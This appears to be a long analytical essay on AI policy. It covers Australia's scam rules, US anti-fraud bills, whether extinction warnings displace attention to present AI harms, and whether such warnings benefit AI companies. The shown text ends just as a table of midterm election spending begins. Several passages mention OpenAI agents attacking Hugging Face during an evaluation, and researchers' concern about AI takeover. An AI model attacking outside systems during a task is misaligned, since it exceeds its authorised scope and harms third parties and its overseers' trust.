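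Australia's Scams Prevention Framework makes banks, telephone companies and digital platforms share responsibility for scams. Parliament passed it in February 2025, and from 31 March 2027 companies in all three sectors will have to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Courts will be able to impose penalties of up to 50 million Australian dollars per breach, and victims will be able to sue for damages, according to Gilbert + Tobin (2026). Information Age's *Scammed?* reports that the financial ombudsman can divide the cost of one scam among several companies. A victim who saw a fake Facebook advert and then sent money through two banks would not have to prove that one company was entirely to blame.

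The government has also proposed automatically refunding verified losses below 3,000 Australian dollars. Consumer groups want the limit raised to 10,000. The companies reply that automatic refunds would attract fraud. In Information Age's *Scam victims could get automatic payouts*, the head of the telecommunications industry's association calls them a "honeypot" and says people in other countries have arranged for an acquaintance to scam them and then claimed compensation. He has an obvious interest in keeping refunds low, but a low limit does reduce that risk. It also means that people who lose larger sums, such as their savings, would have to prove that a company broke its duties.

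Nobody can yet say whether the framework reduces scams, because its main duties have not taken effect. By March 2026 the Australian Treasury had identified 15 major delays in setting it up, according to the national audit office, ANAO. The complete system is due by the end of 2027. The delays have more to do with drafting rules for three industries than with concern about superintelligence.

### Police and new criminal laws

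Banks and platforms can make fraud less profitable, but only governments can arrest the people who run it or free the workers they hold. Many of the gangs operate in Cambodia and Myanmar, outside the jurisdiction of police in their victims' countries. In early 2026 Congress was considering at least five bills against foreign scam syndicates (Kelliher, 2026, *US Congress Targets ‘Pig-Butchering’ Scams as Cybercrime Outpaces Policy*). One of the broadest, the Dismantle Foreign Scam Syndicates Act, would set up a task force under the secretary of state to press foreign governments and coordinate American agencies.

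Kelliher gives two reasons not to expect too much. First, crackdowns led by China pushed the gangs to look for victims elsewhere, including in the United States, so enforcement in one country can move the losses to another. Second, the bills are much tougher on the Chinese state than on the platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges that the gangs rely on. Mark Bo, who has written a book about the scam compounds, told her that pursuing China's supposed "guiding hand" could distract from the banks, crypto firms and company agents that move the money.

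Other federal bills target AI itself. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced in late 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI. The AI Scam Prevention Act, from the same winter, would ban using AI to copy someone's voice or image with intent to defraud. Fraud of this kind is already illegal, so both bills would help mainly where prosecutors can identify and catch the offender, which is difficult.

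The NO FAKES Act could reach further because it also applies to companies. It would give people control over digital copies of their voice and appearance, with damages of up to $750,000 per violation, according to TechTarget's *NO FAKES Act advances*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Suing a gang in Myanmar is pointless, but a celebrity whose face is used to sell fake investments could demand that a platform take the adverts down. The Act would do very little for a pensioner whose grandson's voice was cloned for a single phone call.

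### Should the law govern use or training?

The critics' second claim is an example of a broader argument that governments should regulate what people do with AI and mostly leave training alone. SE Gyges, a writer on AI, makes this case in *Some Rough Notes on AI Policy*. Gyges would mainly regulate the companies that sell AI services and the organisations that use them. Gyges's proposals include telling people when they are dealing with AI, restricting its use for surveillance, and clarifying how product liability applies, so that companies are liable for failing to warn about known dangers and for selling unreasonably dangerous designs.

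Gyges thinks training is different because most people who train models do harmless work for academic or expressive reasons, and the law should treat training as free speech. Rules on training may also serve someone else's purpose. Gyges points to nuclear regulation, which many people see as a way to kill projects with red tape, and to housing rules that enrich existing landlords. A policy that does not address a specific wrong is unlikely to do any good.

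Gyges doesn't discuss scams, but the liability proposal fits them well, since a company that clones voices without checking consent has arguably sold a dangerously designed product. The disclosure proposal would be less useful because scammers won't tell their victims that they are chatting with software. Rules on use restrain people who obey the law, so they reduce fraud only when they apply to law-abiding companies whose services criminals need.

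Many supporters of compute rules accept most of this. Heim and Koessler write that rules should address many harms at the point where people use AI, and that criminal law and liability should "of course" not depend on training compute. In their scheme, most legal requirements for AI are unrelated to compute. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer from the legal research institute LawAI, advises policymakers to decide which harm they want to prevent before choosing a method. By that standard, a government worried about fraud should start with banks, platforms and telephone companies, while one worried about losing control of a superintelligence has reason to start with training.

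Safety researchers can reply that nobody designed GPU limits to stop scams. Scher and colleagues say their proposed halt is primarily a response to misaligned AI and the danger of an AI takeover, so its failure to stop fraud is not a flaw.

They also have a good argument that rules on sale and use come too late to prevent the danger they fear. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before the company had sold them to any customer. Liability applies only after the damage, which is tolerable when a bank can refund the victim but useless if nobody survives to sue. Scher and colleagues add that once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments have to control inference as well as training. That would require far more intrusive supervision of ordinary computers.

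Gyges and these researchers disagree less than it first appears. Gyges accepts disclosure and government supervision for the largest, most advanced training runs, and that covers much of what California and the European Union already require. They still disagree about bans, limits on small clusters, and export controls, which Gyges thinks have failed to hold China back and have made cooperation harder.

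Scher and colleagues also recommend their proposed halt to people who don't fear misaligned AI, because it would reduce other dangers such as mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI. A halt might well prevent some future misuse, but it would leave today's models in use, which scammers already have.

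## Has concern about extinction displaced concern about present harms?

Concern about extinction has probably not displaced much concern about present harms, although researchers have properly tested only one part of the claim. Reading about extinction does not seem to make people worry less about the harm AI does now, and legislatures have passed laws on both. There is much less evidence on whether work on catastrophe takes government time and money away from present harms.

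Displacement could happen in people's minds, on institutions' agendas or in budgets, and each needs its own evidence. A voter can worry about both extinction and fraud, but a parliamentary committee has to divide limited time between superintelligence and bank fraud, and a foundation has to divide a limited budget.

### Do people worry less about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim directly. The two political scientists, who work at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. They recruited them through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology:

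- Study 1, on 1 February, had 3,000 American participants.
- Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

In each study, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

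The extinction headlines did make the larger danger seem more real. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. If the distraction claim is right, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen at the same time. Mostly they did not:

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
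|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

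A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many, a few will look significant by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

The only fall in the table is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate risks would have a smaller impact. It just misses the threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, so critics can fairly call it a warning sign. But it did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The published effect in Study 3 and its unadjusted P value of 0.45 imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as the one in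 Study 2 is therefore unlikely to be a general effect.

These results are good evidence against the idea that a frightening story about the future makes present problems seem trivial. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post from the safety side of the debate, treats them as a refutation of the whole distraction claim. It adds that Hoes was hardly biased in favour of the extinction scenario, since she had called it "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

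She was right to be careful, because participants didn't have to choose between risks. They could rate both extinction and biased hiring software eight out of ten, whereas a newspaper editor has limited space on the front page. The control group also read nothing, so the main comparison was between extinction stories and no stories. Critics worry that an extinction story may appear in place of one about fraud, which this comparison didn't test. Five headlines, read once, also can't reproduce months of coverage. And the participants were members of the public, who don't decide what a legislature debates or what a foundation funds.

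Other research suggests that people can hold both concerns. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI researchers about 18 dangers. Both groups thought existential dangers were much less likely than economic disruption or loss of privacy, but more damaging if they happened. The team had emailed 8,000 researchers, so the few who answered may not be typical. A single survey cannot show whether one worry has grown at the expense of another, but these voters clearly still recognized dangers other than extinction.

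Some campaigners complain that warnings of extinction get too little reaction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for groups that want the public more involved in AI policy, argue that these warnings have not led to sustained mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to picture exponential growth or to see themselves in the story. They say concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, extinction usually competes poorly for public attention, though the weeks after Coxon's resignation in September 2026 may have been an exception.

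### When does one worry compete with another?

In July 2021, Scott Alexander responded to a *Washington Post* article in which the economist Daron Acemoglu urged people to worry about what AI was already doing instead of about superintelligence. In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argued that the two kinds of problem were "naturally aligned" and that nobody had to disparage one to promote the other. He admitted that he often did this himself, because he found much of the concern about present-day AI unconvincing.

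Some readers defended Acemoglu by arguing that attention is limited, as Richards and colleagues would two years later. In the Astral Codex Ten post *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Alexander accepted that this could make sense, but he asked what people would think of similar arguments. One example was that we should stop worrying about police brutality and worry about officers who fake evidence. Two others were that we should forget nuclear war because of the civil war in Ethiopia, and forget pandemic preparedness because people are dying of pneumonia. He thought these two were possible in theory but that nobody would ever make them.

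His best example is the police. Someone who is angry about police brutality is probably more likely to care about faked evidence, since both give people reason to distrust the police. Similarly, someone who starts to distrust AI companies after reading about extinction may have reason to distrust what those companies say about bias and fraud.

The other examples are less convincing. One reader of Astral Codex Ten remembered articles from early 2020 that told people to worry about flu instead of a new disease with a few thousand cases. Another described real displacement, writing that people in Britain were so preoccupied with Covid that some did not get a lump checked until the cancer had gone too far.

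A third reader gave what seems to be the best answer, that whether concerns compete depends on the resource. The Senate can't debate two bills in the same minute, but philosophy students talking late at night can worry about as many things as they like. The public's attention lies somewhere in between. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten added that worries compete only when one of them takes up a large share of attention, and that long-term AI risk did not. That was reasonable to write in 2021, but it is less so after September 2026.

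Warnings about extinction could also hurt campaigns against present harms without drawing attention away from those harms. According to one commenter, campaigners get only two or three chances in a generation to persuade the public that something from science fiction is a real danger. If warnings about superintelligence make everyone who worries about AI look silly, people who campaign against biased algorithms may lose credibility too. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are some evidence against this, because extinction headlines did not make immediate harms seem less likely to participants. However, Hoes and Gilardi did not measure how credible participants found the people giving the warnings.

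### What governments discuss

At the end of 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people who fear catastrophe, looked for signs that concern about extinction had displaced concern about present harms. He examined policy, internet searches, social media followers, funding and a parallel with environmentalism, and considered none of them conclusive. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on his findings.

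The policy evidence was mostly reassuring. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, deception, privacy and job losses as well as very large training runs. Joy Buolamwini, who complained that month that hypothetical harms were drawing away legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and transparency. The bills are weak evidence, because they are easy to introduce and most never become law.

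At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth combined democracy, human rights and fairness. Grunewald accepted this as some evidence that concern about extinction was crowding out concern about present harms. But the organisers had said in advance that existing international processes and national governments could deal better with bias and misinformation. Grunewald compared this with environmental summits, which tend to discuss climate change and leave litter to local councils.

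Google search interest in algorithmic bias, AI ethics and autonomous weapons rose after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. Grunewald also built a statistical model that accounted for general interest in AI. In the model, when searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity normally varies), searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that no other hidden cause drives both kinds of search, which he concedes is unrealistic. A Senate hearing on AI, for example, could lead people to search for both.

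Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily Bender all gained followers on Twitter (now X) unusually fast around the time extinction was in the news, likely because journalists writing about extinction wanted an opposing view and so gave critics a larger audience. However, the critics' greater fame did not necessarily bring more help to the people they speak for.

Grunewald was least sure about environmentalism. Critics rarely accuse climate activists of distracting from air pollution, even though air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths. But this may only be because environmentalists agree more about the risks, so the lack of criticism is weak evidence about whether climate change takes attention away from air pollution.

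Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, make the opposing case in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the dangers into 14 categories, including discrimination, privacy violations and the exploitation of workers and natural resources. Researchers had documented many of these harms in detail, yet the British summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, in which rich democracies discussed common rules for AI, concentrated on technical safety and catastrophe. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues call this difference a "visibility gap" and argue that it is unfair, because AI disproportionately harms marginalised communities, who have little say in such meetings.

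The Zurich experiments cannot refute their argument, because it does not depend on what the public thinks. A summit can shape international policy for years even if most voters never hear of it. But a review of research on harms shows only that they are real and well documented. It does not show how much time officials spent on each subject before and after the extinction warnings, or what they would otherwise have discussed in the two processes. Without the fear of catastrophe, there might have been a summit on bias, or no summit at all.

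*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The paper also argues that both the extinction debate and the usual lists of immediate harms neglect people in poorer countries.

Later events in Britain fit neither side's account very well. In February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute had grown out of preparations for the summit and owed its existence largely to fear of catastrophe. Its new remit covered chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also fraud and child sexual abuse, with a criminal misuse team run jointly with the interior ministry. Ministers also said that the institute would not judge questions of bias or free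 speech. Its work on scams was a gain for people mainly concerned about fraud, but dropping discrimination was a loss for those mainly concerned about biased algorithms.

### Laws passed since 2023

If fear of extinction had taken over lawmaking, there should be many laws about frontier models and few about present harms. By early December 2026, there were important laws of both kinds, even leaving aside the rules on scams:

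| Place | Laws on the most powerful models | Laws on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | None; President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 | The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones |
| California | SB 53, signed in September 2025 | SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots |
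| New York | The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 | A companion-chatbot law, in force since November 2025 |
| European Union | Duties for the largest general-purpose models since August 2025 | Bans on AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also makes platforms remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. California requires operators of companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner, to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to software. New York has similar rules.

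These laws followed scandals with identifiable victims. Parents whose teenage children had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots campaigned for limits on companion bots. The European ban followed public anger in early 2026 over people using xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs. Fear of superintelligence did not stop legislators from responding. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the frontier-safety law and the companion-chatbot law two weeks apart.

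The table does not show how many laws there would have been without the extinction debate. Critics also have a better example in the European Union than any of these. The law that introduced the ban on intimate imagery also postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses borrowers, from August 2026 to December 2027. Products with AI built in have until August 2028. The duties meant to prevent catastrophic risks from the largest models had started on time.

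Fear of extinction does not seem to have caused this pattern, although the distraction claim predicts it. The European Commission proposed the delay because technical standards were not ready and it wanted to reduce the burden on European companies. The high-risk rules also affect far more businesses than the rules for the largest models, so more businesses had a reason to lobby against them.

The two kinds of regulation often have the same opponents. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he ended both the reporting rules for large training runs and the sections on discrimination and fraud. In the summer of 2025, some Republicans tried to stop the states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, which would have threatened both frontier-safety laws and many protections against present harms. In that fight, at least, child-safety groups and people who fear catastrophe helped each other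 by opposing the plan, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1.

### Staff in Washington

People can also influence an agenda without passing a law, for example by supplying the staff who advise legislators. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy is the main funder associated with effective altruism, and most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

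Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies*, which quotes the *Politico* story at length but is much more hostile, reports that at least two of the fellows were at a closed Senate meeting on AI in September 2023. It also reports that Open Philanthropy had given the research organisation RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, and that a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, sent other policy groups a plan for licensing advanced AI. Alstott said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep his name and the document off the public internet.

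Critics quoted in the story feared that this network was drawing attention away from more pressing problems. Open Philanthropy replied that it did not promote particular policies through Horizon and had no role in choosing the fellows. That answers the charge that it dictated bills, but not the broader worry, because a funder that chooses only the subject still affects what a busy senator's office knows about. According to *Politico*, Open Philanthropy's website also said that fellows would help draft legislation.

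The reporting shows that people worried about catastrophe had unusual access to Congress, but it does not identify a bill on discrimination or fraud that failed because of them. Their access also seems to have achieved less than the critics feared. Congress never passed the licensing plan, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with a present harm, later passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2.

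### Would the money have gone to present harms?

Money is the clearest example of a limited resource, but records of how it is spent are poor. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked AI safety grants, estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety by 2023, around 12 per cent of its total giving. Rough estimates put all donors' spending on AI safety research in 2024 at somewhat more than $100 million.

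Work on present harms has rich supporters too. Grunewald found that the Ford and MacArthur foundations kept making large grants in 2023 to organisations such as the Algorithmic Justice League and Gebru's DAIR. On 1 November that year, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, but gave no timetable. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years.

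That is about $100 million a year from one coalition, so the two fields seem to receive roughly the same amount. The comparison is very approximate, because Humanity AI also pays for work on education and culture largely unrelated to preventing harm, and some AI-safety grants pay for research on cyberattacks that criminals could carry out now. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may soon make these figures out of date. Its founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and much of that could go to AI safety.

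Even a large difference would not show that one field had taken the other's money. For that, one has to ask what the donors would have done otherwise:

money displaced = funding for present harms without concern about extinction − actual funding for present harms

It is fairly clear that Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is not taking most of its AI safety money from work on present AI harms such as scams. Its other large programmes include malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. If its staff stopped believing in AI catastrophe, they would probably move most of the money to those causes, not to algorithmic fairness or help for fraud victims. A reader of Astral Codex Ten feared that very large hypothetical stakes could draw money into useless AI research while people died of malaria. That is a serious objection to spending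 on AI safety, but it is not evidence that scam victims lose funding.

Displacement is more plausible among governments, and among donors who are interested in AI specifically and have to choose among its dangers. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and a technology ministry could have spent that money on other AI problems. Talented students may be even scarcer than money. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends work on existential risk, cites a 2023 *Washington Post* report on how elite universities such as Stanford had become fixated on an AI apocalypse. A student who joins a laboratory to study superintelligence can't spend those same years auditing welfare algorithms, though some of these students would have gone into finance, not work on present harms, if they hadn't feared extinction.

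Philanthropy matters even less for fraud, because banks, telephone companies and the police pay for most of the work against it. Donors spend $100 million or so on AI safety each year, about 0.5 per cent of what Americans reported losing to internet crime in 2025. Moving all of that money to fraud prevention might do some good, but donors do not write the rules for banks and platforms.

### Testing each step of the argument

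Swoboda and colleagues, the philosophers who formalized the distraction claim, examine the supposed effects of extinction talk on investment, executives' influence, public debate and legislation. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether the effect would draw attention away from present harms.

They accept that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have a lot of influence over AI policy, as they do over tobacco and energy policy, but tobacco and energy executives usually play down the dangers of their products. Even if debate turns towards the future, companies often have to respond to present harms because these damage their brands. Google's chief executive called the biased and inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024 and took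 the feature offline. A company that deliberately frightened people about the future would also risk stricter regulation.

People who doubt that concern about extinction has displaced concern about present harms point to California's legislation in 2024. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, partly because it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. The example became less clear-cut a year later, when he signed SB 53, which also addresses catastrophic risks, but he did not have to abandon the deepfake laws to do so.

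The philosophers also question whether attention to one danger must reduce attention to another. Like Richards and colleagues, they think work on present harms may make a later catastrophe less likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the damage present systems do to society and politics could worsen other existential risks. If so, some work on present harms also helps prevent extinction, and it makes little sense to ask which of the two causes it takes money from. But the paper describes possible mechanisms without estimating their size, so the overlap could be small.

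Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be "some" distraction. Someone worried about bias might put effort into cleaning a model's training data, which someone worried about superintelligence might consider useless. In such cases the two groups want different things from the same engineers and regulators.

Their analysis shows that the critics have not proved their case, but it does not show that the critics are wrong. Their claim that attention to present harms has held steady or grown depends mainly on Grunewald's data from 2023. They also borrow his explanation of the British summit, so the two works are not independent evidence. Their version of the argument also leaves out officials' limited time, where displacement is most likely.

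### What would show displacement?

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) contrast the Zurich experiments with the argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, and conclude that the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention are still open questions. Researchers could answer some of them.

An experiment could have participants spend weeks reading about fraud, bias or extinction, then divide a fixed sum among campaigns against all three instead of rating each danger separately. Congressional staff or journalists would be better participants than the general public because they decide what others hear about. If those who had read about extinction gave less to the campaigns against fraud and bias, that would be much stronger evidence of displacement than any rating on a ten-point scale.

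Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is also close to a natural experiment, because it was unrelated to the number of people being scammed that week. Researchers could count stories about AI-enabled fraud in the same newspapers before and after 8 September. If these fell sharply while other crime reporting stayed level, coverage of extinction probably displaced them. If they rose, as interest in AI's critics did in 2023, concern about extinction probably drew attention to fraud as well.

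The best evidence on whether concern about extinction has drawn budgets away from present harms would be records of funding and staffing decisions. They might show that a foundation turned down a group that helps fraud victims in the same round in which it started to fund AI safety, or that a ministry moved investigators from consumer protection to frontier models. Critics have not yet produced a clear example of either. But most such records are private, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that there are none.

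Congress may offer the best test. Bills that it has not passed by early January, when the current Congress ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. These could include the SCAM Act, on fraudulent advertising, and the NO FAKES Act, on digital copies of people's voices and faces. The new Democratic majorities will probably want to pass a law on frontier AI at about the same time. If committees then hold hearings on superintelligence while these two bipartisan bills wait for theirs, critics will have an example of concern about extinction displacing concern about present harms, which they have lacked so far.

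## Does talk of extinction serve the AI companies?

Talk of extinction has probably helped some AI companies, but there is little sign that they invented it for that purpose. Critics often treat three arguments as one, though any of them could be true even if the other two were false. The marketing argument is that warnings advertise how powerful AI is and so attract investors. The capture argument is that warnings lead to rules only large firms can afford to follow. The acceleration argument is that people who feared AI founded, funded or joined the companies that now build it.

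### Warnings as advertising

Gary Marcus claimed in September 2026 that the net effect of the movement had been to enrich the leading AI companies. He had argued that March, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, that people who announced that superhuman AI was close gave the companies "essentially free publicity", and that investors then paid for a promise the companies have yet to keep. He said these people also persuaded the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. Marcus thinks this is partly why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reacted so aggressively when Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in control. Hegseth signed a contract with OpenAI instead.

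Marcus mostly blames people outside the companies and thinks most of them meant well. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow is harsher. In *A Pascal’s Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), he calls worry about intelligent AI a distraction at best and "a cynical marketing ploy" at worst.

A warning and a sales pitch do both present the technology as enormously powerful. But Marcus doesn't estimate how much the publicity was worth, and Swoboda and colleagues explain the investment boom more simply, by the success of ChatGPT. Anthropic's stock market listing doesn't settle the question either. Its prospectus warned that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. yomoyomo (2026) regards this warning as a kind of sales talk in *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること*, but the same column quotes another Japanese writer, Masayuki Hatta, who points out that a prospectus exists to disclose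 risks and can protect a company in later lawsuits. An honest company and a cynical one would both have included the warning. Investors bought the shares anyway, but they may have ignored the warning rather than been attracted by it.

Warnings of extinction seem a poor way for AI companies to win over the public. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll for November's midterm elections said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Fear of extinction is only one cause of this hostility, because many people also worry about their jobs and electricity bills.

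Timnit Gebru suggests a different benefit to the companies, which yomoyomo also reports. When a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so badly, not why the bridge decided to fall. Saying that a model "went rogue" may draw attention away from the company that failed to contain it. This is a good criticism of the language, but the language has not protected OpenAI from scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack. A legal advocacy group has sued the company, California's attorney general has subpoenaed it, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

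### Did the companies want these warnings?

Mowshowitz thinks the way companies treat their staff refutes both the marketing and the capture arguments. When Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews with AI company staff about existential risk, most of the speakers were former employees. He says companies discourage current staff from discussing the subject, mainly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that a company that wanted to spread the message would not silence its employees, and the most worried employees would not have to resign to talk.

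Some of them also gave up or risked a lot of money. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Scott Alexander, October 2026) mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions.

This is strong evidence that the companies did not stage the resignations, but weaker evidence about their chief executives. A company could welcome an essay in which its leader warns of danger and presents the company as the responsible choice, yet fear a researcher who calls it reckless. The pressure is also far from total. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he gave his estimate, and in July 1,300 employees of American AI laboratories signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

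Alexander's historical evidence is better on the executives. Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he feared an arms race and hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to work on the problem. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually cooperate with an international body. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money. Amodei's September 2026 essay therefore revived an idea he had supported nine years earlier, when he had no company of his own to promote.

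Alexander also points out that academics with no stake in these companies share the fear, while Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, does not. He concludes from all this that the stories about corporate motives are "clearly false". He is right about where the fear came from, but Marcus's claim is about the effect of the warnings. Warnings can make money for the people who give them, even if those people are sincere and the warnings are true.

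Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, but he doesn't dismiss him as a salesman. He calls Coxon's account of the laboratories "disconcerting (and plausible)", as quoted in Talking Points Memo.

### Rules that only large companies can afford

The capture argument is most popular on the American right. Vice President JD Vance asked in September why the largest AI companies were begging for regulation, and suggested it might be a "Trojan horse" to protect them from competition, according to the conservative newsletter Dossier. David Sacks had accused Anthropic a year earlier of using fear to capture regulators at the expense of start-ups. In November 2025 he complained of "propaganda money", most of which came from effective altruists, according to Fortune. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, says effective altruists want to take control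 of AI away from ordinary Americans.

The economics behind the argument are sound. Many costs of complying with a law are fixed, so they weigh more heavily on smaller firms. Suppose testing, audits and lawyers cost $10 million a year. That is 2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.02 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. Large companies might welcome this cost if it kept smaller rivals out. Dossier predicts that Amodei's plan would keep them out, and calls the result a cartel.

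However, Anthropic's proposed rules exempt most of the firms that the cartel would supposedly crush. Its June 2026 framework covers a developer only if it builds very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up with 20 employees would be exempt. California's law has a similar revenue threshold for its extra duties.

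The rules could still favor the largest AI companies, because a challenger just above the $500 million threshold would feel the costs more than Anthropic does, and Congress could later lower the threshold. Bans on open-weight models are a more serious concern, because free models compete directly with the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other companies have warned Congress against such bans, though several of them profit from open models and the chips that run them.

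The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, tried to document a coordinated campaign in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. It found that Hedley now helps lead one of the two nonprofits that supported the employees' letter, and that many people involved had worked for or received money from effective altruist organisations. It also found that Anthropic is the largest contributor to Republican congressman Jay Obernolte's campaign committee and the second largest to Democrat Ted Lieu's. Both men introduced AI safety bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. These connections show a close network with influence in Congress. But people who agree about a danger tend to work together and fund one another, so the connections don't show that the purpose was to protect Anthropic from competitors.

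### Lobbying and election money

If the large companies were using fear to obtain regulation, we would expect them to have lobbied for it consistently, but OpenAI has not. In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. The company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened SB 1047 before giving the bill cautious support, and endorsed its milder successor, SB 53.

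People linked to the two companies then financed opposing sides in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), began in August 2025. Its rival, Public First, followed some months later. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
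|---|---|---|
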